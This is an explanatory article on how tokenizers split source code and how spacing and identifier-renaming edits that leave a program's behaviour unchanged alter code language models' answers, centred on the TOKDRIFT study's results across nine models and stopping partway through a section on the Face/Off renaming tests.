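# How Formatting and Naming Changes Alter the Tokens and the Output of Code Language Models

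## How compilers and language models cut up the same code

A code language model is a neural network that takes in text, usually instructions mixed with source code, and produces more text, such as a repaired function, a translation from Java into Python, or a description of what a program does. Before the network runs, a separate program called the tokenizer splits the input into short strings called tokens and replaces each one with a number. Compilers and interpreters also start by splitting source code into tokens, but they follow the grammar of the programming language, whereas a language model's tokens are based on counts of which characters tend to appear next to each other in a large body of text.

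Programmers can put a space after a bracket or leave it out, and they can call a variable `sortedLst` or `sorted_lst`. The program behaves the same either way, but the language model receives a different sequence of tokens. *TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025), a study from the University of Waterloo, found that this sometimes changes the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

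### Lexing

A compiler or interpreter begins with lexing, which splits source code into grammar tokens, the smallest units of the language's grammar. These are identifiers (the names of variables and functions), keywords, operators, and literals such as numbers and quoted strings. In an example from Li and colleagues, `x+1` always yields three grammar tokens: the identifier `x`, the operator `+` and the literal `1`. `x + 1` yields the same three, because the spaces only separate the tokens.

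The *Lexical analysis* chapter of Python's language reference requires whitespace between two neighbouring tokens only if they would otherwise be read as a different token. So `ab` is one token and `a b` is two, but `+a` and `+ a` both produce the tokens `+` and `a`. Java's compiler similarly discards white space and comments after they have separated the tokens, according to the *Lexical Structure* chapter of Oracle's Java specification.

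Both languages take the longest run of characters that forms a legal token, even when the result is invalid. Java's lexer cuts `a--b` into `a`, `--` and `b`, a sequence that cannot occur in a valid program. Putting a space between the minus signs, as in `a- -b`, produces the valid sequence `a`, `-`, `-` and `b`.

### Byte-pair encoding

A language model has to represent English, many programming languages and misspelled comments with one fixed list of tokens. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues note in *TokSuite* (2026) that someone could write such a list by hand for a programming language alone. Natural language is too open-ended for that, so developers estimate the list from data.

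The usual method is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress files. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split rare words into pieces. The vocabulary starts as the set of single characters. The algorithm then repeatedly counts how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in the training text and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. The developer chooses the number of merges in advance, and the final vocabulary size is that number plus the size of the starting set. The resulting tokens are called subword tokens because many are smaller than a word.

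Sennrich and colleagues supply a toy training text in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. At the start, `e` stands before `s` in "newest" and "widest", which makes 6 + 3 = 9 occurrences. The pair `s`, `t` also has 9, `w`, `e` has 8, and `l`, `o` has 7. If ties go to the pair that comes first, and without the end-of-word marker that the original adds, the first four merges are these:

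| Merge | Count | New token | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `e` + `s` | 9 | `es` | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·es·t, w·i·d·es·t |
| `es` + `t` | 9 | `est` | l·o·w, l·o·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| `l` + `o` | 7 | `lo` | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |
| `lo` + `w` | 7 | `low` | low, low·e·r, n·e·w·est, w·i·d·est |

To tokenize new text, the software splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order in which it learned them. The word "lowest" does not occur in the toy text, but it becomes `low` and `est`. This split happens to match how English builds the word, but the procedure does not take word structure into account, and "lower" becomes `low`, `e`, `r`. Capitalizing "lowest" increases its token count from two to four (`L`, `o`, `w`, `est`), because the merge of `l` and `o` does not apply to `L`.

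Real vocabularies are much larger. *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists sizes from 32,016 tokens for Code Llama, Meta's 2023 code model, to 262,144 for Google's Gemma 3. Many start from the 256 possible bytes instead of from letters, so they can represent any character.

A tokenizer's vocabulary usually allows several segmentations of a string, or ways to cut it into tokens. With a toy vocabulary, "lowest" could be `low` + `est`, `lo` + `w` + `est`, or six single letters. The tokenizer returns only the first, which is called the canonical segmentation. Developers train a model on canonical segmentations, as Xu, Liu and colleagues point out in *Are you going to finish that?* (2026). Other segmentations of the same string are therefore largely absent from its training data.

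### Pretokenization and the space in front of the word

Without restrictions, BPE would merge across word boundaries until common phrases became single tokens. This shortens sequences but has drawbacks. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) gives the example of the number 2022. A model that receives it as a single token has to learn arithmetic for that token separately, while a model that receives four digits can reuse what it has learned about each digit.

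Most tokenizers split the text into chunks, called pretokens, before BPE starts. This step, pretokenization, follows a fixed rule, usually a regular expression, which is a formula that describes patterns of characters. BPE then merges only within each pretoken, so a token is at most one pretoken long (*TokEval*, 2026). For example, if the rule splits at spaces, "New York" cannot become a single token, however often the two words occur together.

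The pretokenization rule strongly affects what the vocabulary contains. In *How Much is Enough?*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) trained 396 tokenizers on between 1 and 900 gigabytes of text. Under all three learning algorithms they tried, a very high share of the common pretokens became single tokens. They also cite Velayuthan and Sarveswaran's observation that pretokenization can affect the result more than the choice of algorithm does.

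By convention, a splitting rule cuts to the left of the space between two words, so the space goes with the second word. A vocabulary made this way can contain " factorial" with a leading space, but not "factorial " with a trailing one. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) reprints several of the regular expressions in use, and many of them allow an optional space at the start of a chunk. Most words in running text follow a space, so the form with the space is usually the more frequent one, and BPE merges frequent strings into single tokens.

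Newer rules also let characters other than a space attach to the front of a word. *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) gives the pattern for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with added length limits. In this pattern, a word chunk consists of letters with at most one other character in front. That character can be anything except a letter, a digit or a line break, so it can be a space, a dot, an underscore or an opening bracket. The pattern also matches groups of one to three digits, runs of punctuation, and leftover whitespace.

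Dagan and colleagues built a variant called Punct that keeps characters such as the dot and the tab from attaching to a word, and compared vocabularies of 32,000 tokens. Punct encoded code in 86 percent as many tokens as the tokenizer of Meta's first Llama model. The figure was 81 percent with GPT-4's pretokenization rule and 69 percent with no pretokenization. Letting a dot join a word therefore saves tokens, but one token can then mix an operator with part of a name.

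### Three small edits

The table shows how real tokenizers split code before and after three harmless edits. The examples with "factorial", "sorted" and `main` come from Li and colleagues.

| Code | Subword tokens |
|---|---|
| `.factorial` | ".factor", "ial" |
| `. factorial` | ".", " factorial" |
| ` sortedLst` | " sorted", "L", "st" |
| ` sorted_lst` | " sorted", "_lst" |
| `():` and a line break | one token |
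| `() :` and a line break | "()" and " :" with the line break |

In the first pair, a pattern like GPT-4o's puts the dot and the letters into one chunk. BPE then merges part of that chunk into ".factor", evidently a common string, and leaves "ial" over. The tokenizer therefore splits the code in the middle of the name, while the grammar splits it after the dot. If a space follows the dot, it attaches to the letters instead, and the two tokens match the two grammar tokens. Few programmers would write `. factorial`, but in the translation task that supplied this example, the model gave the correct answer only with the space.

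The second pair shows how the tokenizer of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, splits the same name in two naming styles. In `sorted_lst`, the underscore and the letters after it form a single token, "_lst", while in `sortedLst` the abbreviation is split into "L" and "st". This is a fragment change because, even ignoring spaces and underscores, the pieces are "sorted" and "lst" in one version and "sorted", "L" and "st" in the other. Adding a space before `String` in `(String` does not cause a fragment change, because the token "(String" is replaced by "(" and " String", which keeps the name whole.

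Most splitting rules keep a run of punctuation marks in one chunk, and BPE merges the runs that are common in source code. Xu and colleagues found both `):` and `():` as single tokens. When `def main():` ends a line, the line break can also join the `():` token. Python's lexer produces four tokens from the same characters, one for each bracket, one for the colon and one for the end of the line. Adding a space before the colon splits the language model's token in two.

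All of these edits change both the characters in the code and how the tokenizer splits them. If the model's output differs after an edit, the comparison alone does not show which of these two changes caused the difference.

### From tokens to an answer

Each token has an ID number that identifies one row in a table of vectors, the embedding table. The network receives that row, called the token's embedding, rather than the token's letters. The embeddings of ".factor" and " factorial" are separate lists of numbers, and any similarity between them comes from training.

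The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates the vector at every position using information from the positions before it. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final hidden state to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In greedy decoding, the model always adds the most probable token to the text, then repeats the calculation. Li and colleagues used this method to get deterministic outputs, since it involves no random choice. This makes it possible to compare the answers before and after an edit. A small difference can still grow, because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next.

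### Edits that preserve the program's behaviour

Such a comparison is fair only if the edited program still does what it did before. Adding a space between two grammar tokens on the same line is generally safe in both languages, so `f(x)` can become `f( x )`. Adding a space inside a grammar token is not safe, because it can split the token. In Java, for example, `-=` is one operator, but `- =` is two. Removing spaces is also risky because it can merge tokens, as when the two keywords `static void` become the single identifier `staticvoid`. Li and colleagues' software therefore parses the program first, then inserts exactly one space between two grammar tokens of chosen kinds.

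The exception in Python is whitespace at the start of a line. Python's lexer compares each line's indentation with that of earlier lines and produces INDENT and DEDENT tokens, which mark where a block of code begins and ends. Java marks blocks with curly braces, so programmers can indent as they like. Python also allows any indentation when an expression continues over several lines inside brackets.

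Reformatting must leave text inside quotation marks unchanged in both languages, because a space there is part of the data. Python's f-strings, which insert the value of an expression into text, are a less obvious case. If the variable `foo` holds the string "bar", then `f"{ foo = }"` produces ` foo = 'bar'`, with the spaces and the variable's name included. Changing the spaces around that equals sign or renaming `foo` therefore changes the program's output.

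Renaming is generally safe if every occurrence changes and the new name is not already in use. Names are case-sensitive, and a single missed `sortedLst` in a program that now defines `sorted_lst` is an error. Names that other code relies on are harder to change. Java's own library defines `toCharArray`, so a program that calls `to_char_array` instead will not compile. A Java method marked `@Override` replaces an inherited method and must keep its name. Li and colleagues leave such methods unchanged, along with imported names and names that appear only in calls. They also use a function's new name in any benchmark tests that call it by name.

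A tool that converts naming styles can also change a Python program's behaviour if it adds or strips leading underscores. One leading underscore keeps a name out of `from module import *`, and two make the interpreter rewrite the name when it appears inside a class.

### Why the same edit affects models differently

Developers of different models train their tokenizers on different text and choose different learning algorithms and splitting rules. Altıntaş and colleagues note that the tokenizer of Google's T5 cannot represent curly braces, which makes the model a poor fit for many programming languages. More often, tokenizers differ only in how many tokens they use for the same code. In a comparison by Dagan and colleagues, GPT-4's tokenizer used 25 percent fewer tokens on code than the first Llama tokenizer, and GPT-2's used 19 percent more.

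Models with the same brand name may or may not share a tokenizer. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Llama 4 have less than half of their vocabulary in common, whereas Qwen2.5 and its coding version use an identical tokenizer. Code Llama inherited its tokenizer from Llama 2, whose tokenizer came from the first Llama.

The splitting rules also differ between models. Most of the recent models in *Incremental BPE Tokenization*, including Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek 3.2, split text with regular expressions, but Gemma 3 only applies a rule about spaces and Code Llama has no pretokenization. GPT-4o's pattern starts a new chunk where a lower-case letter meets an upper-case one, so no token can span the `dL` in the name `sortedLst`. A rule that keeps all adjacent letters together would allow BPE to form such a token.

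To measure how often this makes a practical difference, Li and colleagues applied the same renaming and spacing edits to a set of benchmark programs and counted, for each of four model families, how many edited programs contained at least one fragment change. A program counts once for every edit that altered it.

| Model family | Renaming edits with a fragment change | Spacing edits with a fragment change |
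|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 946 of 2,238 (42%) | 3,489 of 12,804 (27%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 946 of 2,238 (42%) | 3,489 of 12,804 (27%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1,248 of 2,247 (56%) | 4,423 of 12,804 (35%) |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 1,293 of 2,247 (58%) | 4,084 of 12,804 (32%) |

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder have the same totals, so their tokenizers probably split this kind of code in nearly the same way, even though the models come from different companies. DeepSeek-Coder's tokenizer splits it differently. At least 934 of the 12,804 spacing edits must have broken up or joined the pieces of a name for DeepSeek-Coder but left them unchanged for Llama 3.

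## A test of nine code models on 24 harmless rewrites

A change in how the tokenizer splits a program matters in practice only if it changes the model's answer. To measure how often that happens, Li and colleagues gave nine code models 1,546 tasks that each contain a program. They tested each model on the original program and again after applying one spacing or naming rule to it. They ran tests on every answer and counted how often the result changed between pass and fail. Li and colleagues released the study as a preprint in October 2025 and published it in July 2026, with the same abstract, in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

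### Tasks and scoring

The tasks come from eight existing benchmarks, four with Java programs as input and four with Python programs.

| Task | Source | Java inputs | Python inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | HumanEvalPack | 164 | 164 |
| Summarization | HumanEvalPack | 164 | 164 |
| Translation into the other language | Avatar | 246 | 244 |
| Translation into the other language | CodeNet | 200 | 200 |
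| Total | | 774 | 772 |

In bug fixing, the model receives a faulty program and must return a working one. In translation, it turns Java into Python or Python into Java. In summarization, it describes a program in English. A description can't be run, so Li and colleagues ask the same model to write a program from it, and they test that program. A flip in this task can come from the description or from the code that the model writes from it.

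An answer counts as correct only if it passes every test for that task. To make this standard fair, Li and colleagues first repaired the benchmarks. HumanEvalPack's Java programs still had the snake_case names of the Python programs they came from, so they converted the names to camelCase, the usual Java style. They also corrected faulty tests, standardized how programs print numbers, and dropped ten Avatar tasks they could not fix. These repairs apply equally to the original and the edited programs.

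### Models and rules

Li and colleagues tested a small, a medium and a large model from each of three families: Llama-3 (Meta), Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba) and DeepSeek-Coder (DeepSeek). The small models have 1.3 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the medium ones 6.7 to 8 billion, and the large ones 32 to 70 billion. All nine had received extra training in following instructions and used greedy decoding.

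Six of the 24 rules change naming style. In Java, they convert camelCase names such as `closestPair` to `closest_pair`, `ClosestPair` or `CLOSEST_PAIR`. In Python, they convert snake_case names to the other three styles.

The other eighteen rules insert a space between two neighbouring grammar tokens. Li and colleagues took the ten most frequent combinations in the benchmarks for each language. Four appear on both lists, which leaves sixteen rules. They then added two broad rules for both languages. One puts a space after every operator directly before an identifier, and the other also does this when another operator follows. "Operator" here includes brackets, colons and similar marks, so the second rule turns `(l: list):` into `( l: list) :`.

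The software applies one rule at a time, at every place in the program where it fits, and leaves the program unchanged if there is no such place. Each Llama and Qwen model received 15,042 edited inputs across all 24 rules, and each DeepSeek model received 15,051. The total for the nine models is about 135,000 comparisons between an original and an edited program.

### Accuracy change and sensitivity

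Li and colleagues measure the effect of a rule in two ways. For an input x, let Y₀(x) be 1 if the model's answer to the original program is correct and 0 if it is not. Let Yᵢ(x) be the same for the program after rule i. Suppose there are n inputs and the rule alters k of them. Then:

accuracy change = (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ(x) − Y₀(x)), summed over all n inputs

sensitivity = (1/k) × Σ |Yᵢ(x) − Y₀(x)|, summed over the k altered inputs

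In the first sum, an answer that goes from wrong to right cancels one that goes from right to wrong, while in the second, both count as 1. The second formula also leaves out inputs that the rule did not alter, because greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same input.

For example, suppose a rule alters 80 of 100 inputs, and five answers go from right to wrong while four go from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, (4 − 5)/100, but sensitivity is 11.25 percent, because the result changed for nine of the 80 altered inputs. A reader who saw only the accuracy change would conclude that the edit hardly mattered.

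Neither measure counts a change from one wrong program to a different wrong program, so the text of the answers changes more often than these numbers show. Sensitivity is most informative alongside accuracy, because a model that fails every task before and after the edit has a sensitivity of zero and looks perfectly stable.

### How often the answers flipped

Sensitivity, the share of edited programs that produced a different test result, averaged 9.26 percent for the naming rules and 8.29 percent for the spacing rules across the nine models.

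The number of flips in each direction can also be calculated from the published accuracies and sensitivities. Sensitivity gives the total number of flips, and the change in accuracy gives the difference between gains and losses. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, the spacing rules caused 731 flips and a net loss of 25 correct answers, so 378 answers went from right to wrong and 353 went from wrong to right. The last two columns of the table show the results of this calculation for each model.

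| Model | Sensitivity, naming | Sensitivity, spacing | Spacing: right to wrong | Spacing: wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 3B | 11.48% | 10.22% | 713 | 595 |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.68% | 10.99% | 791 | 616 |
| Llama-3 70B | 9.43% | 8.51% | 603 | 487 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 7.73% | 7.07% | 459 | 446 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.95% | 8.87% | 633 | 503 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 8.27% | 5.71% | 378 | 353 |
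| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 9.88% | 8.36% | 635 | 436 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.95% | 8.71% | 615 | 500 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 8.95% | 6.26% | 418 | 383 |

Across all nine models, the extra spaces turned 5,245 correct answers into wrong ones and 4,319 wrong answers into correct ones, so about 45 percent of the changes were improvements. The net loss was 926 correct answers, or 0.8 percent of the roughly 115,000 edited inputs. The spaces lower accuracy slightly on average, but they mostly change which tasks the model gets right.

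Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was the most accurate model in the study, getting 70 percent of the Java tasks and 76 percent of the Python tasks correct. Li and colleagues report that its overall flip rate was 6.09 percent, or 916 flips in 15,042 edited inputs under all 24 rules.

The preprint also reports that the rate for this model reached 60 percent under a single rule, but it does not name the rule or give the number of programs it altered. The rule cannot have altered every program, because flipping 60 percent of 1,546 answers would take 928 flips, more than the model had under all the rules together. Each experiment in the study combines one model, one benchmark and one rule, so the figure may well come from a benchmark in which the rule altered only a handful of programs. If it altered five, for example, three flips would give 60 percent. The 6.09 percent rate is a much better guide to how the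 model behaves.

### The rules with the most and the least effect

Accuracy fell most for Llama-3 8B on Java under the broadest spacing rule, from 43.15 to 34.88 percent, or from 334 correct answers to 270. That net loss is far too large to come from answers changing at random. In Python, the same rule left the model's score unchanged at 385 of 772. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B showed a similar gap between the languages, with a net loss of 38 correct answers in Java and a net gain of one in Python.

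The next table gives the accuracy change for selected spacing rules, in percentage points averaged over the nine models. A dash means Li and colleagues did not use the rule for that language.

| Where the rule adds a space | Example | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator before an identifier or operator | `(l: list):` → `( l: list) :` | −2.90 | −1.21 |
| Operator before an identifier | `+len(x` → `+ len( x` | −1.68 | −0.95 |
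| Dot before an identifier | `.factorial` → `. factorial` | −1.15 | −0.62 |
| Inside an empty pair of brackets | `alpha()` → `alpha( )` | −1.09 | −0.72 |
| Operator before a semicolon | `++;` → `++ ;` | −0.82 | – |
| Opening bracket before an identifier | `(String` → `( String` | −0.36 | −0.40 |
| Between two closing brackets | `))` → `) )` | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Closing bracket before a colon | `):` → `) :` | – | −0.02 |
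| `++` before a closing bracket | `++)` → `++ )` | +0.16 | – |

The order is much the same when Li and colleagues rank the rules by sensitivity. The two broad rules are the only spacing rules with an average sensitivity above 10 percent. They include the edits of many narrower rules, so they change a program in more places at once. The rules for a space after a dot, inside empty brackets and before a semicolon rank next, in that order. The models were less sensitive to conversions between camelCase and snake_case than to the other naming rules.

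An average change close to zero can hide sizeable changes in individual models. A space between a closing bracket and a colon changed average Python accuracy by only 0.02 points, but Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gained 1.29 points and DeepSeek-Coder 33B lost 1.03. A space between `]` and `)` lowered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's Python accuracy by almost three points, while no other model's accuracy changed by as much as one point.

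Small differences between rules can also affect results in ways that would be hard to predict from the rules themselves. One Java rule puts a space between a closing bracket and a semicolon, as in `) ;`. Another puts a space between any operator and a semicolon. Brackets count as operators, so the second rule makes all the same edits as the first, plus others such as `++ ;`. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B gained nine correct answers under the narrower rule and lost 26 under the wider one.

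### Model size

The large models were less sensitive to spacing changes than the medium ones, by 23 percent in the Llama family, 28 percent in the DeepSeek family and 36 percent in the Qwen family. But in all three families, the medium model was more sensitive to spacing than the small one.

Li and colleagues checked these differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models' matched results by size and tests whether they lean in one direction more than chance would explain. For spacing, the large models differed significantly from both smaller sizes in every family. The small and medium models differed significantly only in the Llama family, where the medium model did worse.

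Sensitivity to naming changes did not differ significantly between model sizes. In the Qwen family, it rose slightly with size, from 7.73 percent in the smallest model to 8.27 percent in the largest. The study therefore gives no good reason to expect a bigger model to handle an unfamiliar naming style better.

The small models may look less sensitive to the rewrites than they are. Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B solved 34 percent of the Java tasks in their original form, compared with 57 percent for the 7B model, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. It probably could not solve many of the tasks under any formatting. Another small technical difference is that the three large models ran with 16-bit numbers and the other six with 32-bit numbers.

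Model family also mattered. Llama-3 70B was more sensitive to spacing than Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, even though it has more than 40 times as many parameters. Llama-3 is a general-purpose model, while the other two families were built for code, which may explain some of the gap. The study includes no general-purpose version of Qwen or DeepSeek, which would help test this explanation.

### Benchmark leads of about one point

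Developers sometimes announce a new model as an advance because it beats an older one by about one percentage point. Li and colleagues argue that formatting effects are too large to ignore when the margin is that small.

A rough calculation suggests that accuracy can change by one or two percentage points even if the new formatting is no harder for the model than the old. If a rule alters all 774 Java programs and flips 8.29 percent of the answers, about 64 answers flip. If each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of √64 = 8 answers, or about one percentage point. On a benchmark with 164 tasks, the same flip rate gives a standard deviation of more than two points.

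Four of the nine models had almost the same accuracy on the original Java programs, so they are useful to compare. The table shows their accuracy under three of the spacing rules.

| Model | Original | Space in `.*` | Space after a dot before an identifier | Broadest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 58.01% | 56.59% | 55.43% | 53.10% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.36% | 58.14% | 56.72% | 56.07% |
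| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 57.36% | 57.75% | 59.43% | 56.33% |
| Llama-3 70B | 57.24% | 58.66% | 57.24% | 56.85% |

On the original programs, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B came first and Llama-3 70B came last, with six fewer correct answers. The rule in the third column changes `.*`, which Java uses in lines such as `import java.util.*;`, to `. *`. With this change, Llama-3 70B came first and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B came last. With a space between each dot and the identifier after it, DeepSeek-Coder 33B led by more than two points.

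Formatting could not have reversed the larger leads or changed which of the nine models came first. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B never fell below 67 percent in Java or 73 percent in Python, and no other model exceeded 60 percent in Java or 70 percent in Python under any rule.

A one-point lead on a benchmark of this size is weak evidence in any case. With 774 tasks and an accuracy of 57 percent, a score has a standard error of about 1.8 points because it depends on which tasks were selected. A bigger benchmark would reduce that error and average out flips that go randomly in both directions, but it would not remove a consistent loss like Llama-3 8B's in Java. A tester has to run the benchmark in more than one format to detect such a loss.

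### What the design leaves open

The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 on short benchmark programs in two programming languages. Li and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other network architectures or to tokenizers that work on single characters or follow a language's grammar. They did not test any remedies.

The study includes no neutral edit for comparison, such as rewording the instruction but leaving the program unchanged. Greedy decoding makes each flip repeatable, so the edit caused it. But if a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, almost any change in the input might switch its output from one to the other. Without a neutral edit, the study cannot separate this general instability from a specific sensitivity to spacing and names.

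Many of the edited programs also look odd, since few programmers write `alpha( )` or put a space before every semicolon. The flip rates measure the effect of applying a rule without exception, and two ordinary house styles may differ less than that.

### Tests on newer models

Tests published in 2026 used newer models and mostly larger edits. They also tended to involve coding agents, programs that let a language model search files, run commands and edit code over many steps.

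Of these tests, the one in *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) accounts most carefully for random variation. It used 54 real software issues from the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Software rewrote the surrounding code with 14 kinds of change that preserve behaviour, such as swapping the two branches of an `if` statement, renaming local variables or adding code that never runs. None of the 14 kinds alters only whitespace. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each run in two agent programs.

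Agents give varying answers even to an unchanged task, so one failure after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark, but only six of the falls were statistically significant. The largest fall was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, and three issues accounted for about two thirds of it. Even with 20 runs on each side, the change on a single issue had to be at least roughly 25 points to be significant.

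On SWE-bench Verified, the cost of a successful agent run also rose in all eight combinations, by 4.0 to 22.9 percent. A flip rate counts only changes between pass and fail, so it would miss this kind of effect.

Memorization could also explain such falls. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the issue descriptions and code of SWE-bench Verified, changing names, the order of definitions and parts of the implementation. Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points for four models, including GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. When Chen and colleagues made the same kinds of change to issues created after the models' release, success rates held steady, though the agents still did more work. This suggests that the models had partly memorized the older benchmark and lost that advantage when its text and code changed.

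The same could be true of some flips in Li and colleagues' study. HumanEval and CodeNet, two of the collections behind its tasks, date from 2021, so the models may have seen some of the programs in training. Li and colleagues did not repeat their test on newer programs. However, memorization would not easily explain why so many flips were improvements.

The location of an edit may also matter. *Consistent or Sensitive?* (2026) tested five tools that revise code in response to a reviewer's comment, using nine kinds of equivalent rewrite and more than 10,000 edited programs. The tools were most sensitive to edits in or near the code the comment referred to. Li and colleagues applied each rule throughout the program, so their results cannot show whether a space near a bug has more effect than one elsewhere.

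The newest models in these tests are Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested how well agents based on them analysed security flaws in code before and after common kinds of restructuring. Their success rates fell by an average of 32 to 38 percent of the original rate, depending on the type of change. These edits change the code much more than an extra space does, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about formatting. The effects again went in both directions, as adding locks around shared data raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7 to 26.7 percent but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63.3 to 30.0 percent.

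## What renaming identifiers does to code models

Renaming a variable can change how the tokenizer splits its name and what the model can infer from it, even when the program runs the same way. For example, converting `sorted_lst` to `sortedLst` keeps the words, so it mainly affects the split. Replacing the name with `var0` also removes the hint that the variable holds a sorted list, and replacing it with `even_count` falsely suggests that the variable holds a count.

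The naming rules that Li and colleagues used only convert between casing styles. Other researchers replaced the words themselves, and some of the losses they measured were far larger.

### Classifying a change in the split

To see whether the flips happen because names are split into different tokens, Li and colleagues sorted the edited programs by how their token boundaries changed. Their software lists where each subword token starts before and after an edit, correcting the positions for any characters the edit added or removed. It ignores new boundaries that come only from the inserted space or underscore. It labels a program "merged" if boundaries only disappeared, "split" if they only appeared, "mixed" if both happened, and "unchanged" if neither did.

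The name `sortedLst` can illustrate all four labels:

| Pieces before | Pieces after | Label |
|---|---|---|
| sorted · L · st | sorted · lst | merged |
| sorted · lst | sorted · L · st | split |
| sorted · L · st | sort · ed · lst | mixed |
| sorted · Lst | sorted · lst | unchanged |

The first two rows use Llama 3's actual splits, and the last two use invented ones.

Each program gets a single label, so one re-split name removes even a long program from the unchanged group. For Llama-3 and Qwen2.5-Coder, most fragment changes under the naming rules were splits (767, against 105 merges and 74 mixed cases), probably because the original casing style is more common in training text. Under the spacing rules, an extra cut inside a run of punctuation can also trigger a label, so the naming results show more clearly what happens to names.

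### Flip rates with and without a fragment change

The table shows sensitivity for the largest model in each family. The last column, calculated from the published rates and counts, estimates how many fewer flips there would have been if programs with a fragment change had flipped only as often as programs without one.

| Model | Rules | No fragment change | Fragment change | Extra flips as a share of all flips |
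|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Naming | 8.13% | 11.21% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Naming | 6.58% | 10.57% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Naming | 6.61% | 10.82% | 26% |
| Llama-3 70B | Spacing | 7.24% | 11.89% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Spacing | 5.09% | 7.37% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Spacing | 5.80% | 7.12% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B under the naming rules, these rates amount to 85 flips among the 1,292 programs without a fragment change and 100 among the 946 with one. At the first group's rate, the second group would have had about 62 flips, or 38 fewer. Those 38 are about a fifth of all 185 flips.

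Results flipped more often when a change altered how the tokenizer split a name. This held in all nine models, for both naming and spacing rules, so the link is unlikely to be chance. But most of the sensitivity remains in programs where every name was split as before, so re-split names cannot be the main reason these models react to a new casing style or an extra space.

Even the estimated extra may be too high, because a long program with many names is more likely to contain at least one re-split name and also contains more edits of every other kind. The results for mixed programs, which have at least two boundary changes, also suggest this. Under the spacing rules, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B flipped on 12.10 percent of mixed programs, compared with 6.48 percent of those with splits only. Li and colleagues did not compare programs of equal length or with equal numbers of edits.

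However, the model can receive different tokens even in the "unchanged" group. "Lst" and "_lst" count as the same piece in this analysis but have different embeddings, and a space between a bracket and a colon changes the tokens without changing any name. Some of the flips in this group could therefore come from tokenization. The analysis can only estimate the effect of re-splitting names.

### Casing as information

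Casing also carries some meaning. Python programmers usually write constants in capitals and give classes names such as `GameBoard`. A model that has learned this convention may treat a variable called `TRIANGLE_AREA` as a constant.

The accuracy figures from Li and colleagues fit this explanation, though the effects are small. In Python, converting names to capitals lowered average accuracy by 0.85 percentage points and converting them to the class style lowered it by 0.29, while converting them to camelCase raised it by 0.29. In Java, no naming rule changed the average by more than 0.32 points. Capitals also tend to split names into more tokens. The tokens for `triangle_area` are " triangle" and "_area", while those for `TRIANGLE_AREA` are " TRI", "ANGLE" and "_AREA". Converting names to capitals therefore changes both the naming convention and the token split, so the 0.85-point drop in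 Python could come from either change or both.

Capital letters also affect models in ordinary prose. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) changed only the letter case of passages in test questions and measured attention, the weight a model gives to each token when it updates the others. Capitals or alternating case drew attention to a passage in every text model they tested that does not reason at length before answering. The extra attention did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Changing the case can also change the tokens, so this experiment does not separate the two causes either. Still, the extra attention is one possible reason why changing a name's case could affect the output even if its pieces stay the same.

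### Placeholder and misleading names

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), at Nanjing University, changed the words in names as well as their form. Their test framework, Face/Off, shows a model the same program under four sets of names:

- the original names
- similar words, chosen with the help of a small code model
- placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`
- misleading names, taken from an unrelated program

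The software renames only functions, parameters and variables that the program itself defines, and checks that nothing else has changed. The main models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. They summarized programs, matched them to descriptions and completed unfinished ones. Smaller models and an embedding service, which turns text into vectors for comparison, were also tested on code search.

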